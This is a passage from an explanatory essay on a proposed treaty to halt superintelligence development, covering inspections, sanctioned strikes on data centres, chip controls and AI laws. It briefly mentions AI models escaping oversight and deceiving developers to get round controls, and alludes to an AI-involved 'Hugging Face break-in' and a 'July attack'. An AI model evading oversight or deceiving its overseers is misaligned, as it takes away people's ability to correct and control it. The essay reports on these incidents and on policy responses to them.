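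Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily when they are unsure about a danger. But Berg asked fairly small groups of scientists to postpone some of their experiments for a few months. The AI treaty would require companies worth more than a trillion dollars to give up their main line of work for an unknown number of years.

### Inspection and the use of force

If one government suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the order, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. This might be one of its more effective provisions, because the people working on a secret project may be afraid of what they are building.

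The United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, a serious weakness in the draft treaty's inspection procedure. Each challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, whose only initial members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose system the draft imitates, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. The two countries would still have spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But a country that couldn't check its suspicions might be more likely to cheat or attack.

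The draft allows attacks, but governments should normally try diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans first. If these fail and there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a member country may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It must limit the attack to what is necessary, explain publicly what would make it stop, and end the attack once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

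They write this down because a threat deters better when everyone understands it. But a country outside the treaty has not promised to accept an attack peacefully, and some of those countries may have nuclear weapons. The evidence would often be poor too, because a building full of computers looks much the same whether they are training a dangerous model or an ordinary one. A mistaken strike could start the kind of war the treaty should help prevent.

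### Countries outside the treaty and power within it

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught up. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to argue against one company pausing alone.

To attract other governments, the draft offers them security and access to AI chips. Countries that stayed out normally couldn't buy the chips or the machines that make them. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much tougher than those of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which North Korea left before testing a bomb. They might also deter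 countries from joining, since a government would give up control of an important industry and couldn't easily get it back.

The two founding members would have unusual power over everyone else. They could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations. They would also appoint the head of the technical body, and each could veto its decisions. The draft lets them add members to the council but does not oblige them to. A government could misuse the surveillance of researchers and data centres in its own country. The United States and China might also want to hold back a third country's AI industry for reasons unrelated to safety.

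Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that only one to ten people controlled. This is in some tension with their belief that developers are not on course to control such a system at all. The reply is better suited to people who are optimistic about alignment, since they have more reason to worry about who would control the system. Giving other countries votes on the council could also reduce the danger, though negotiations would then take longer.

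The politics are difficult. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall. Trump was about to host China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

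### Why the institute wants limits early

Barnett, also one of the draft treaty's main authors, argues in his August 2026 paper that a government that waits until the danger is clearer, as it might reasonably prefer to do, may by then be unable to act.

His main reason is that training a model is much easier to prevent than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres until a dangerous model exists, but after that they would have to watch every small cluster that might have a copy.

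Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training normally leaves copies on many machines. Even a company that had never released its model could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. An experiment that hurt nobody could therefore still make every later agreement harder to verify, which gives governments a reason to care about it.

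Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build another model that could. Some existing models may already meet this definition, since METR tentatively attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. If they do, part of the opportunity that Barnett wants to protect has gone. His argument would still support stopping before more capable models exist, but no longer the draft's assumption that people can safely run all current models without supervision.

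Other changes could take the choice away. AI chips could spread through smuggling and ordinary sales, companies could learn to train large models across many small sites, and economies could become so dependent on AI that voters would reject limits. Barnett thinks some of these changes are reversible. A government could resist lobbying by AI companies, for example, or improve a monitoring system that someone had defeated. But he considers it almost impossible to undo the discovery of a more efficient training method or the release of a dangerous model.

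He also says that nobody knows how much of any of this would be too much, so governments should act early. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the unmarked threshold, this could have justified a halt years ago. It is more convincing for the modest measures that Barnett wants now, which would be useful even if governments never imposed a halt:

- locating existing AI chips and requiring new ones to report where they are
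- keeping chip production in a small number of countries
- developing reliable ways to monitor what chips are doing
- making AI companies report their models' abilities and any incidents
- starting talks between the United States and China.

In 2026, RAND recommended keeping options open. Barnett's list is compatible with that advice, because a government that knows where the chips are can still let companies continue. The draft treaty would require much more. Its signatories would give up the chance of building superintelligence soon, along with the lives that Bostrom hopes an early launch would save.

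But if Barnett is right, governments that let development continue without monitoring will gradually lose the option of stopping it, without ever choosing to. A strategy of flexibility therefore needs some early restrictions, at least on where chips go and what companies may keep secret. It would also need a date or a measurable sign for reconsidering a halt, because otherwise governments could put off the decision until a halt was no longer possible.

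### What the law requires before a model is released

No country has adopted limits like those in the draft. Existing laws mostly require developers to document how they manage risks and to report serious incidents, and only some of these duties apply before a company releases a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach this figure in about 12 days. If such a developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes oversight while the company is using it internally. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three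 months.

This is more than most laws require for unreleased models, but the developer does its own assessment, and the public does not see the summaries. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework. The act does not let the state stop a training run on the grounds that the developer's framework is too weak.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Under the act, a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar attack as a loss of control. It might still have to report the attack under a category covering models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if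 the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to consider these risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

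However, the Act generally does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Under its introductory text, the duties for models should also not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether this exempts a model that does AI research, since its work may end up in a later product. The exemption is more likely to cover a model that a company trained only for an experiment, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the July attack.
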